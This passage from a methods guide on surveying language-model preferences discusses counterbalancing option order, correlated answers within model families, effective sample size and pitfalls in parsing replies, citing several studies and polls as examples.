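Counterbalancing means presenting the options in each order equally often, so that the surveyor can measure position bias and average it out. With two options it needs no extra runs, since 100 runs can be split into 50 in each order. Neither option then gains from its position in the average, even if the surveyor doesn't know how large the bias is. This is useful because 50 runs per order measure the bias only roughly. When the choice is close to even, the difference between the two orders has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points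 either way.

Reversing a list of three options leaves the middle one in place, which matters because some models may prefer that position. In one of Yin's tests at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour. Rotating the list (ABC, BCA, CAB) puts each option in each place once. *CCD-Bench* used the same principle, known as a Latin square, for its ten options, which have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models leaned more towards early options as lists grew, although its questions had right answers, unlike questions about favourites.

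Averaging over both orders can hide a weak preference. Yin and colleagues chose pairs of colours in which neither was a consistent winner, and at temperature 0 each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time. Combining the two orders therefore gives close to 50–50, as if the models had no preference. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and colour pair showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. In their numerical example, adding random noise to the scores raises one option's share over both orders from 50% to 62.5%. A higher temperature, where the developer allows it, can therefore reveal a preference that counterbalancing alone would miss.

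Counterbalancing also doesn't correct for the choice of options. Harrington's models named octopus most often as their favourite animal, but a survey that asks "dogs or cats?" can't show this. It would probably show a large win for dogs, and swapping their order wouldn't change that.

Swapping the order of the options only sometimes removes bias caused by their labels. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that some researchers found that the letters A, B, C and D influence models more than the options' positions do, and others found a bias towards "A" in 43 models even when the order was random. If "A" always marks the first option, swapping the options gives each of them the letter equally often, and averaging the results balances out both the label and position biases. But if "A" always marks the blue button, or if the label is the word "blue" itself, the label moves with the option and its bias remains.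 The surveyor then has to change the labels as well, as YouGov did when it replaced red and blue with purple and yellow.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials of yes/no questions on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, varying the order, the labels and whether the question asked about approval or opposition. The largest apparent biases towards yes or no came almost entirely from the word and its position. In several of the newest models, however, flipping the question alone showed almost no bias, while the full design revealed a pull towards a particular verdict that swapping words or positions could not detect. As an alternative, Huang let the models state their decisions freely and had a second model record them. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

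Finally, counterbalancing can't undo the effect of forcing a choice. *Utility Engineering* (2025) concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, some countries ranked above others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth point, GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries tied. Both versions were balanced for order, so the ranking depended on whether a neutral answer was available.

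The ranking may be meaningful despite the neutral answers, since a person who says "either is fine" may still choose the same biscuit every time. But a headline about which lives an AI values more should mention that the model had no option to call them equal.

### A preference that survives both orders

If "sweet" beats "bitter" whichever comes first, something other than position must be responsible. When both orders are used equally often, a model that always picks the first word, or always the second, chooses each word half the time. "Sweet" received 90.6% of the replies, so at most about 19% of replies could have come from models that chose purely by position, and that assumes all the other replies were "sweet". There is a real pattern in how these models respond to the prompt, whether or not we call it a preference.

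*Utility Engineering* makes a similar argument with prices. Offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. In both orders, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Its choices followed the value of the offer, and order decided only the $3,000 case. Whether to score that case as a tie is a separate question, but layout does not easily explain the consistent choices at the other two sums.

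Models' answers can be just as consistent across larger sets of choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and converted the choices into a score for each outcome. Within the same species, religion or country, saving more members almost always scored higher, as it should, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number saved and the score. This is strong evidence that forced choices can carry information about the options, but weaker evidence about taste, since nearly everyone would agree that saving ten people is better than saving five.

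The models still usually chose "sweet" when the options were swapped, but not when a sentence about coffee came before the question. Alonso says that his results show regularities in one-word replies, not beliefs or a stable personality. The careful claim is therefore that these models usually choose "sweet" when asked this question on its own, with the options in either order. To drop "on its own" from that claim, a researcher would have to put different sentences before the question, including neutral ones, and find that the models still usually choose "sweet".

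## Many models from few families

A survey of 50 models may not be much broader than a survey of four, because most surveys take their models from a few developers. An extra model adds little if a closely related one has already given the same answer. A survey that includes seven models from one family may count nearly the same answer seven times.

### Why models answer alike

Models in one family often answer alike because they share training or ancestry. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, for example, both descend from its V3 base model. Models from different companies can also be related, as when Nous Research built its Hermes 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1. Other links are undocumented. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that a flagship model sold under one company's own brand gave one-word answers indistinguishable from those of one of Alibaba's openly released Qwen models.

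Models also learn from text that other models wrote. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the replies were "serendipity". Parikh then looked for the source in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The base version never gave the word in 199 tries, but after training on example conversations, the model gave it in 27 of 198. Some of those examples contained the output of an artificial random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation, not a proven cause, but it suggests how a habit could pass from one model to the next.

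Models from the same family tend to give similar answers even to trivial questions. Bruckner asked 165 models, in four languages, for things such as a favourite colour, a favourite number or a random city, then matched each model with the one whose answers were most similar. The match came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. About two in five matches still came from a different family, so a shared developer is only a rough guide to which models will agree.

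### The 50-model button poll

In one Opper poll, someone put Tim Urban's version of the button question to 50 models. This poll is separate from the 50-model poll with MrBeast's opening. Blue won by 20 votes to 19, and the other 11 models had no recorded vote.

| Developer | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 |
| Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 1 |
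| Moonshot | 0 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 |
| Arcee | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 0 | 1 |

All seven of Anthropic's Claude models pressed blue, six of them among the first 28 replies. Without Claude, red would have won by 19 to 13. Red also wins if each developer gets one vote, because six developers' models mostly pressed red, four mostly pressed blue, and two split evenly. The average blue share is 44% if each of the 12 developers counts equally, compared with 51% when each model does.

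Neither count is obviously right. One vote per developer gives Arcee, with a single model, as much weight as Anthropic. It also records OpenAI as a tie, which hides a pattern in its votes. All four models older than GPT-5 pressed blue, and five of the six from GPT-5 onwards pressed red. Treating these two generations as separate families would give OpenAI one vote for each button.

Some of the 39 votes should perhaps not be counted separately. Moonshot's two red votes came from Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.5 Fast, which both argued that red guarantees survival whatever others do. Bruckner treats a "fast" listing as another way of serving the same model and removes such duplicates before counting. The reply from Perplexity's Sonar Pro contains numbered citations, so it may partly repeat what people had written about the dilemma online.

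The margin is also small enough for one model to reverse the result. GPT-5.5 pressed blue here, but it pressed red in four of the six smaller polls described earlier. If it had pressed red here too, red would have won 20 to 19.

### How many respondents a panel is worth

Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. The statistician Leslie Kish's correction estimates the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent respondents that would carry as much information:

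effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between two models from the same family. This correlation is 0 if they agree no more often than unrelated models do, and 1 if they always agree. The denominator is called the design effect.

*AI loves octopuses* used 22 models from five companies, an average of 4.4 per company. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3.4 × 0.5 = 2.7, and the 22 models give about as much information as 8 independent ones. The equivalent number would be 22 if ρ were 0 and 5 if ρ were 1.

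The 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured ρ for that survey. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels and found a similar correlation, 0.53, between errors within families. However, preferences may correlate more or less strongly than errors.

The button poll's own votes are enough for a rough estimate. Because the families differ in size, m is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n, which is 5.5. A one-way analysis of variance puts ρ at about 0.27. The 39 votes then carry about as much information as 18 independent votes, and the margin of error on blue's 51% grows from ±16 to ±23 percentage points.

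Almost all of that correlation comes from Anthropic's Claude models. Without them, the estimate of ρ falls to zero, so the remaining models agreed with others from the same developer no more than chance would predict. A single value of ρ therefore doesn't show whether answers are correlated within every family or mainly within one.

The formula also applies to repeated runs, which improve the estimate for each model but don't add models to the sample. With 113 replies from each model and a correlation of 0.5 between replies from the same model, the 2,486 replies about favourite animals count as about 44 independent replies for a claim about models in general. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, 8,830 replies to 350 repeated prompts counted as about 1,716 independent replies.

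### How the line-up changes the total

Tiger came fourth among favourite animals in *AI loves octopuses*, with 4.8% of replies. Grok 3 supplied 4.5% of all replies and almost always answered "tiger", while the other 21 models hardly ever did. Tiger would therefore have almost disappeared from the results without Grok 3. If the panel had included two more models that answered the same way, tiger would have reached nearly 13% and overtaken dog for third place.

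The totals can also hide how many models share a preference. Harrington gives both counts for the same question. Dogs were named about four times as often as cats overall, but seven models named cats more often than dogs, and five named dogs more often than cats. The models that favoured dogs did so strongly, while three of the seven that favoured cats did so by a single reply.

### Similarity between developers

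Kish's formula, as used above, treats different families as independent. A good deal of evidence suggests that they aren't.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. The average similarity between replies from two models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but no one can be sure because developers keep too many training details private.

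These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because replies to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas passed the original study's threshold of 0.8. Pairs of replies to the same prompt passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. The content also converged, with 80.5% of replies comparing time to a river when 15 newer models wrote metaphors about it.

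Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that the original study had no human replies for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison in 13 languages. In every language except Basque, different models agreed with one another more than people did.

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' replies when they were prompted to name a tree, while 31% of people in an older study named it first. With one vote per model, the top answer averaged 75% of votes across 14 categories, compared with 34% for people. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. The difference also reversed for countries, where 66% of the students named the United States first, but it appeared in 2 of the models' 820 replies.

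Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and more accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. A surveyor who includes only the leading models may therefore get a less varied panel than they would expect from the range of companies.

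Two models in the same data, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Anyone sorting a panel by company would have counted the two models as independent.

Models from different developers also show similar personalities. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) tested one model from each of nine developers. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and another model judged from the reply which trait it had chosen. After more than 10,000 trials per model, they ranked 144 traits for each model by how often each trait won. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.763, and the highest, 0.906, was between models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

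The nine models agreed most on the traits they favoured, such as "structured", and fairly well on those they avoided, such as "sycophantic". They differed most on traits in the middle of the ranking, including "poetic" and "playful". Matters of taste, such as a favourite animal, may be more like these middle traits than like "structured", so models from different developers could differ more on them than the average suggests. The same judge assessed all nine models, and its biases may have made their rankings look more alike.

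Correlation between families can shrink a panel much further. Writing ρw for the correlation within families and ρb for the correlation between them, the formula becomes:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρw + (n − m)ρb)

*SynthAVE* measured 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. With those values, 22 models from five companies are worth about 2.5 instead of 8.

Whether to use the smaller figure depends on the claim. If the claim is about what current chatbots say, a lean they all share is part of the answer. But if someone uses their agreement as evidence of something else, such as which button is right or what any intelligent being would like, the shared lean is an error that every additional chatbot can repeat.

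### When five models agree

Questions with a known answer can be used to test Wunderlich's claim that five agreeing models are a stronger signal than one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the relationship between the sentences in each pair, and used the majority view of 100 people per pair as the answer key. Kohli estimated that the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes and panels of five were worth 1.96 on average.

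When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with about 68% for a typical single model. If the models had been independent, the figure would have been more than 99.9%. Keeping only the best model from each family didn't restore independence, as the remaining seven were worth only 1.93 independent votes. So Wunderlich is right about questions like these, as long as nobody counts five models as five separate confirmations.

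Agreement between repeated runs of one model can be even less informative. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed batches of 50 runs on difficult science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. An exploratory check also found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer, because this probability can't be determined from the level of agreement.

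Agreement on a preference question is evidence only about what models tend to say. Suppose a surveyor picks five developers at random, tests one model from each, and gets five identical answers. By the calculation used earlier for repeated runs, the lowest plausible share of developers whose models answer this way is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. If all five models come from a single family whose members always give the same answer, they count as one model, and the lower limit is 5%.

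The result can also depend on which five models the surveyor chooses. In the 50-model poll, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 397B all pressed red. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash all pressed blue. Each group includes models from five developers, and a surveyor who polled only one of the groups could have reported a unanimous result.

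If the 39 voters were split almost evenly, five models drawn at random from them would all agree less than 5% of the time. Unanimity in a panel chosen beforehand is therefore evidence against an even split. The evidence is much weaker if the asker tried several panels and shared the most striking one.

### What counts as one model

Counting models by name is reliable only if each name refers to one model, and an exchange in the comments on *AI loves octopuses* shows that this can be uncertain. Harrington asked Kimi K2 for its favourite animal three times on its developer's website and got "octopus" each time. A commenter who used the model through another company's servers mostly got "cat". To find out why, the commenter tried several versions, with and without a leaked system prompt, 20 times each.

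| Version of Kimi K2 | System prompt | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | Cat 12, dog 10 (two replies named both) |
| Thinking, with reasoning off | None | Cat 13, dog 9 (two replies named both) |
| Instruct | Leaked | Cat 11, no choice 7 |
| Instruct 09-05 | Leaked | Cat 14, no choice 4 |
| Thinking | Leaked | Mantis shrimp 5, otter 4, red panda 3 |

Without a system prompt, the Instruct and Thinking versions gave nearly the same answers. With the leaked prompt, Instruct still preferred cats, though it often declined to choose, while Thinking switched to mantis shrimps and otters. The commenter may also have turned reasoning back on for that last test, which could also explain the switch. No combination of version and prompt reproduced Harrington's repeated octopus answers. He suspected that the website used a newer system prompt than the leaked one, but neither of them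 could confirm it.

The company that hosts an open model may also affect the results. Anyone with suitable computers can host such a model, and a service like OpenRouter may send successive runs to different hosts. In the word-pair study, nine hosts served DeepSeek V3.2 and 13 served Llama 3.3 70B. Alonso reports that the rate of choosing the first word varied by up to about 8 percentage points between hosts of one open model.

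Some or all of that gap could be due to chance. If nine hosts shared a model's 1,200 runs equally, each would have about 130, and identical hosts could easily differ by 8 points. Bruckner's evidence is stronger. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two hosts' copies of the same named model differed as much as different models do.

For instance, a host may quantize the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts do this without saying so. A surveyor can reduce the problem by using one host for each model and publishing the host's name, the model's full version name and the date.

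This still leaves open when to count two versions of a model separately. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories, so counting both seems reasonable. It probably isn't reasonable to count Kimi K2.5 and its "Fast" listing separately. A practical test is to ask both versions a few unrelated preference questions and merge them if their answers differ no more than repeated runs of one version do.

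### Describing the list or generalising from it

A survey that describes only its listed models arguably needs no sampling theory. That 20 of these 39 models pressed blue is a count, not an estimate, so the resemblance between Claude models can't make it wrong. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports how many models agree and how each model's answers change between conditions, because its models are neither representative nor independent.

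The objection is partly right. Nobody has a complete list of models from which to draw a random sample, and any definition of "AI in general" would be partly arbitrary. But a descriptive survey still has to account for chance, because a repeat of the button poll could give red the majority. Its headline also has to name the models or the panel. A headline such as "AI would press blue" generalises beyond the models surveyed, so the mix of families matters again.

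Weighting by family is the simplest correction for such a claim. Each developer's models share one vote, so a company gains no influence by releasing more of them. This lowers blue's share from 51% to 44%. But it also gives a lot of weight to a developer with only one model. The weight of Arcee's single model rises from 2.6% of the total to 8.3%, although one run is weak evidence of how even that model usually answers.

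Family weights also depend on where the surveyor draws the boundaries, and families don't always predict behaviour. *REGARD* (2026) grouped 19 models by the emotional tone of their replies and how often they gave generic ones, and found that family did not predict the groups. Where ancestry is unknown, behaviour on other tasks can help the surveyor group models. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour alone, and the tree placed known relatives together. The surveyor shouldn't form groups from the answers to the survey question itself, because any models that agreed would then look like a family.

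Weighting by use instead estimates which answer a typical user would hear, but the necessary data are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests for openly released models on one service in late 2025. The five most popular of 16 families received 87.4% of the requests shown. Such figures exclude closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's models split evenly in the button poll, so if OpenAI received a large weight, the result would also depend on which GPT model people use most.

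Resampling whole families corrects the margin of error without changing the estimate. For the button poll, a program would draw 12 developers at random from the 12 in the table, allowing repeats, and include all the models of each developer drawn. It would then recalculate the share of blue votes, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the overall share depends on which developers are in the panel. A formula that approximates this procedure gives a margin of about 22 points either way, close to the 23 calculated from the effective sample size.

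This method needs a reasonable number of families. Five companies, as in the octopus survey, give only 126 different combinations to draw. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends resampling whole models instead of individual replies. It suggests having about 20 or more models for the alternative, multilevel modelling, which estimates the variation between models directly. Applying the same guideline to families would mean having about 20 of them, more than either survey had.

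Reporting the answers by model avoids these choices and lets readers make their own. Opper publishes every vote with the model's name, so anyone can group the votes by developer, drop a duplicate or leave out a family. A reader who saw only the total of 20 to 19 couldn't tell that seven of the 20 blue votes came from Claude.

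## Turning replies into recorded answers

A published list of every model's answer helps readers only if each recorded answer matches what the model wrote. The parser that extracts the answers can join two together, split one in half or pick up a word from the model's reasoning. These errors are easy to miss in a preference survey because the result usually still looks like a plausible favourite.

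### A battery that slips by one

Suppose a survey asks for a favourite animal, colour, film, book and play. The model puts each answer on its own line, and the surveyor pastes the reply into a spreadsheet. During the transfer, the line break between "Blue", the colour, and "Seven", the film, disappears.

| Question | Model's answer | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Octopus | Octopus |
| Colour | Blue | Blue Seven |
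| Film | Seven | Dune |
| Book | Dune | Hamlet |
| Play | Hamlet | (empty) |

This can happen because many chat apps display replies in Markdown, a simple formatting language. In standard Markdown, a blank line starts a new paragraph, but a single line break counts as a space. If the model leaves a blank line after every answer except "Blue", the app shows "Blue Seven" on one line, and the surveyor copies it that way.

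Only the animal is still right, but the wrong entries look plausible. *Dune* is also a film, many people own *Hamlet* as a book, and "Blue Seven" could be a shade of paint. A cleaning rule that keeps only the first word of each colour would change "Blue Seven" back to "Blue", removing the one entry that looks odd.

The mistake then affects the totals. If the model gives the same five answers in ten runs and the line break vanishes in two of them, the survey records *Seven* as its favourite film eight times and *Dune* twice, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. The best clue is that the last column has two blanks while the others have none, but a surveyor who takes the blanks for refusals will miss it.

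Many programs save tables as text with a comma between cells, so an answer that contains a comma needs quotation marks around it. Without them, *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* fills two cells and pushes the answer for favourite play into a sixth column.

Counting the cells catches a lost line break or a stray comma, but misses them when both occur in one reply. If the model in the example had named *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* instead of *Dune*, the row would have had exactly five cells. The favourite film would have been recorded as "The Lion" and the favourite book as "the Witch and the Wardrobe", with *Hamlet* in the correct column.

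A question with a known answer can reveal when replies have been recorded in the wrong cells. If the surveyor places "How many days are in a week?" between the film and book questions, the lost line break puts "The Lion" in the cell where "seven" belongs. The extra question should be as dull as possible, because it becomes part of the prompt and could influence the other answers.

### One animal or two

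In the Kimi K2 test described earlier, the commenter counted 22 animals in 20 runs because two replies named both cats and dogs. The result depends on how the parser handles those two replies. The table assumes that they named cats first, as the commenter's summary does.

| Rule for a reply that names both | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Count every animal named | 12 | 10 |
| Count the first animal named | 12 | 8 |
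| Count the last animal named | 10 | 10 |
| Give each animal half a vote | 11 | 9 |
| Leave the reply out | 10 | 8 |

The same 20 replies can therefore produce a 60–40 win for cats or a tie. Half votes are a sensible default because they give every run the same weight. Counting every animal gives more weight to runs in which the model named more than one.

Inconsistent spelling can split one answer into two. Alonso's study of word pairs lists 22 providers, but "Tencent" and "tencent" are two of them, with one model each. In his companion article, Alonso merges the two and counts 21. The model listed under "Tencent" chose the first word 74.6% of the time and the one under "tencent" 63.3%, for a merged figure of 68.9%. The error did little harm, because Tencent has the second-strongest lean towards the first word whether or not the entries are merged.

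In a survey of favourite animals, a program that compares text exactly counts "Octopus", "octopus" and "octopuses" as three different answers. If these receive 15%, 12% and 10% of the replies, "dolphin", which every model spells the same way, wins with 24%, even though octopuses received 37% in total. Converting the replies to lower case, removing punctuation and merging plurals before the count fixes this.

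Synonyms need more judgement. In *AI loves octopuses*, "whale" and "blue whale" together made up over 40% of the answers to the question about the greatest animal, compared with 16% for "human". If the two were counted separately, an even split would put both ahead of "human", but a 30 to 10 split would put "blue whale" behind it. Some of the "whale" answers may have referred to the blue whale, but nobody can tell from the word alone.

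A surveyor who merges answers naming different whales into one count, but counts octopus, squid and cuttlefish separately, gives whales an advantage. The surveyor should choose one grouping rule for the whole list, such as the everyday name of the animal, before seeing the counts. Publishing the ungrouped answers as well lets readers try another rule.

An alias list is a convenient way to write the rule down. *Parser*, part of the documentation for Kreutner and colleagues' survey software QSTN, gives an example in which "Y", "Yes" and "Yeah" all count towards "Yes". QSTN uses the list to add up token probabilities, but an alias list also works for written answers.

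### Finding the answer in a longer reply

Models often explain their answers, and the explanation usually mentions the options they rejected. A person would read "Red is the safe choice, but I'd press blue" as blue, but a parser that takes the first colour records red. Taking the last colour fixes that reply but wrongly records red for "Blue, though I understand why people press red."

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often automatic methods agree with human readers about which option a model chose in multiple-choice tests. Regular expressions, which search for patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, agreed with the human reading 92.5% of the time on average. Agreement fell to 84.3% when the models reasoned step by step and rose to 97.9% when the prompt required a fixed answer format. A specialised extraction model called xFinder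 reached about 95%, and human annotators reached 98.5%. Changing the prompt therefore affected agreement more than switching from regular expressions to xFinder.

A much simpler rule can also do well. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, tested one that splits an option such as "3. sometimes" into "3" and "sometimes" and checks the reply for each part. It picks the option with the largest share of its parts in the reply. If two options tie or nothing matches, it records no valid answer. They compared this rule with four designs of a small neural classifier, trained on about 33,000 to 35,000 examples.

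| Questions | Replies | Matching rule | Best neural design overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological questionnaire, five-point scales | 1,068 | 96% | 90% |
| School science, four options | 481 | 90% | 83% |
| Harder exam, two to ten options | 498 | 74% | 65% |

In further tests with other training data and other base models, no neural classifier beat the rule, though one equalled its 96% on the questionnaire. This is a good reason to try a simple rule first. But the classifiers had at most 125 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern chatbot, so the tests don't show that the rule would beat a leading chatbot used as a parser.

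Accuracy on ordinary replies is probably lower than the figures in the table. Two people labelled each reply independently, and Stroligo and colleagues discarded any reply that the two labelled differently. This removed only 10 of 1,078 questionnaire replies but 126 of about 600 from the harder exam, so the parsers were not tested on many of the most ambiguous replies.

Some replies have no correct reading. For example, "1. sometimes" combines the number of one option with the words of another, and "often" could mean the fourth point on the scale, which has no words attached, or the fifth, "very often". Stroligo and colleagues consider even a bare "(3)" for "3. sometimes" debatable. A parser needs an "unclear" category for these replies. Three of the neural parser designs never used theirs on either exam, although 22% of the replies to the harder one contained no single valid answer. In a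 preference survey, a parser like that would record every refusal as a choice.

The matching rule also makes more errors on some models than on others. On the questionnaire, it recorded the right answer for all of Gemini 3 Pro's replies but only 81% of those from Zephyr 7B, a small open model. Gemini's replies averaged 6 tokens and Zephyr's 40. On the harder exam, where the prompt had no instruction to stick to the listed options, Gemini's replies averaged 86 tokens and the rule's accuracy on them dropped to 74%. If one chatbot gives much longer replies than another, some of the apparent difference in their tastes may come from the matching rule.

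### Replies that hit the length limit

As Poehnelt's blank replies showed, a model can reach the length limit while it is still reasoning. This can happen even when the answer is a single word. Reasoning accounted for 96% of the output tokens Alonso logged in his study.

Alonso began with a limit of 512 tokens and raised it for retries.

| Limit in tokens | Attempts | Usable answers | Success rate |
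|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 49,956 | 46,964 | 94% |
| 3,000 | 1,262 | 465 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 1,043 | 886 | 85% |

The two higher limits supplied 1,351 answers, or 2.8% of those he used. The success rates don't measure the effect of the limit directly, because the retries were all runs that had already failed. Some of the first attempts also failed for other reasons, including 724 that a provider rejected for exceeding its rate limit. Still, nearly two-thirds of the attempts at 3,000 tokens failed, so a surveyor who raises the limit once and still gets blanks shouldn't conclude that the model has no answer.

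Most of the replies that did arrive were easy to read. Of the 48,316 usable answers, 48,091 were one of the two words and nothing else. Another 118 contained only one of the options within a longer text, and 106 repeated the chosen word. For the last one, ERNIE 4.5 300B kept explaining its choice instead of giving only the word, so Alonso entered "evening" by hand and logged the change.

Alonso concludes that the parser was not the problem, since 99.5% of the usable answers were exact. That figure excludes the 818 replies that the parser rejected, all of which came from one model, Reka Flash 3. Including them lowers the share to 97.9%. His main status table lists only 126 of them as invalid and files the other 692 under "model removed". The conclusion holds for the panel as a whole, but Reka produced a usable answer in only 382 of 1,200 runs.

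Truncation can be just as concentrated in one model when the questions are longer. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about outcomes such as shutdown and memory loss, using several question formats. Nous Research's Hermes hit the length limit in 32.4% of its replies, while no other model exceeded 0.8%. Only 37.1% of Hermes's replies contained an answer Hung could score, compared with 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

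This spoiled one of the study's planned comparisons. Hung wanted to know whether Hermes and Llama, which share an ancestor, also share preferences. Their scores across 15 outcomes had a correlation of 0.05. But Hermes also correlated weakly with every other model, which is what one would expect if its remaining answers were mostly noise. Hung therefore doesn't treat the result as proof that the two models prefer different things, and suggests raising the limit and testing them again.

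A truncated reply may still contain what looks like an answer. Hung decided in advance not to use the first line of such replies, because those in his pilot were off-topic, not just cut short. When he later included those first lines as a check, his main result, the share of the differences between models' preferences that depended on the question format, rose only from 87.6% to 87.9%.

The check is not very reassuring, because the five models in the main analysis hardly ever hit the limit, so recovering their few truncated answers could not have changed much. Hung had already dropped Hermes, Claude and Llama from that analysis because they had too many missing scores. The effect on Hermes, where a third of the replies were cut off, remains unknown.

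Dropping every truncated reply can also bias the results. Without a length limit, a model might choose blue in 60 of 100 runs and red in 40, but reason for longer before choosing blue. If a limit cuts off half of the blue replies and none of the red ones, the survey records 30 for blue and 40 for red. Most APIs report why a reply ended, so the surveyor can save this with each answer and count the truncated replies for every model.

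### Asking questions together or apart

Asking one question per run prevents answers from being recorded under the wrong question, but it requires more calls and can change the answers themselves. Kreutner and colleagues measured both effects. They had ten models imitate 7,530 participants in an American election survey, who had rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The models answered all the questions in one reply, one after another in the same conversation, or in separate conversations. This produced 10.8 million answers.

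| Results for Llama 3.3 70B | One battery | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error per answer | 17.7 points | 18.2 points | 17.9 points |
| Mismatch in the spread of answers | 13.6 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Calls per imitated person | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Computing time for all participants | 1 h 35 min | 9 h 29 min | 3 h 22 min |

The spread of answers within groups of participants matched the real data about 8% better with a battery than with separate conversations. Results were less consistent for smaller models. By the same measure, Phi-4-mini did best with successive questions in one conversation and Gemma 3 4B with separate ones. Kreutner and colleagues recommend a battery as the default for surveys with long descriptions of the person to imitate, if the researcher first tests it on the model being used.

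That advice doesn't suit preference surveys well, because it is based on how closely the answers resemble those of real people, and a survey of a model's own favourites has no human answers to match. In the question about gays and lesbians, showing Llama the earlier questions and answers moved its ratings towards the middle of the scale, closer to the human ratings. In a survey of the model's own views, the same shift would be an unwanted effect of the other questions.

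The savings are also smaller, because a question like "What is your favourite animal?" is only a few words long. Much of the extra cost in the experiment came from repeating a long description of the participant 16 times. Alonso's study, with one choice per run and more than 50,000 planned runs, cost $28.60. For most informal surveys, separate runs are affordable and avoid both problems.

### Named fields and forced formats

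If a surveyor does need to ask a battery of questions together, the model can label each answer with its question, as in "colour: blue" and "film: Seven". A parser can then match answers by name instead of by their order. QSTN does this with JSON, a text format with named fields. If the model leaves out the film, the film cell stays empty and *Dune* is still recorded under books.

Many APIs offer structured output, where the surveyor specifies the fields and permitted values and the software prevents the model from generating anything else. This removes misspellings, commentary and double answers, but the surveyor can't tell from the result whether the model would have given the same answer without the restriction.

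In *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, Robert Gambee compared two ways of recording models' preferences between tasks. He gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs drawn from 12 tasks and asked which one they wanted to do, wording each comparison five ways. The tasks included writing a poem, designing a water filter, five harmful projects such as creating a lethal virus, and "Do nothing". In one version, the models wrote freely for up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 nano then identified the choice, if there was one. In the other, structured output forced them to pick one of the two tasks.

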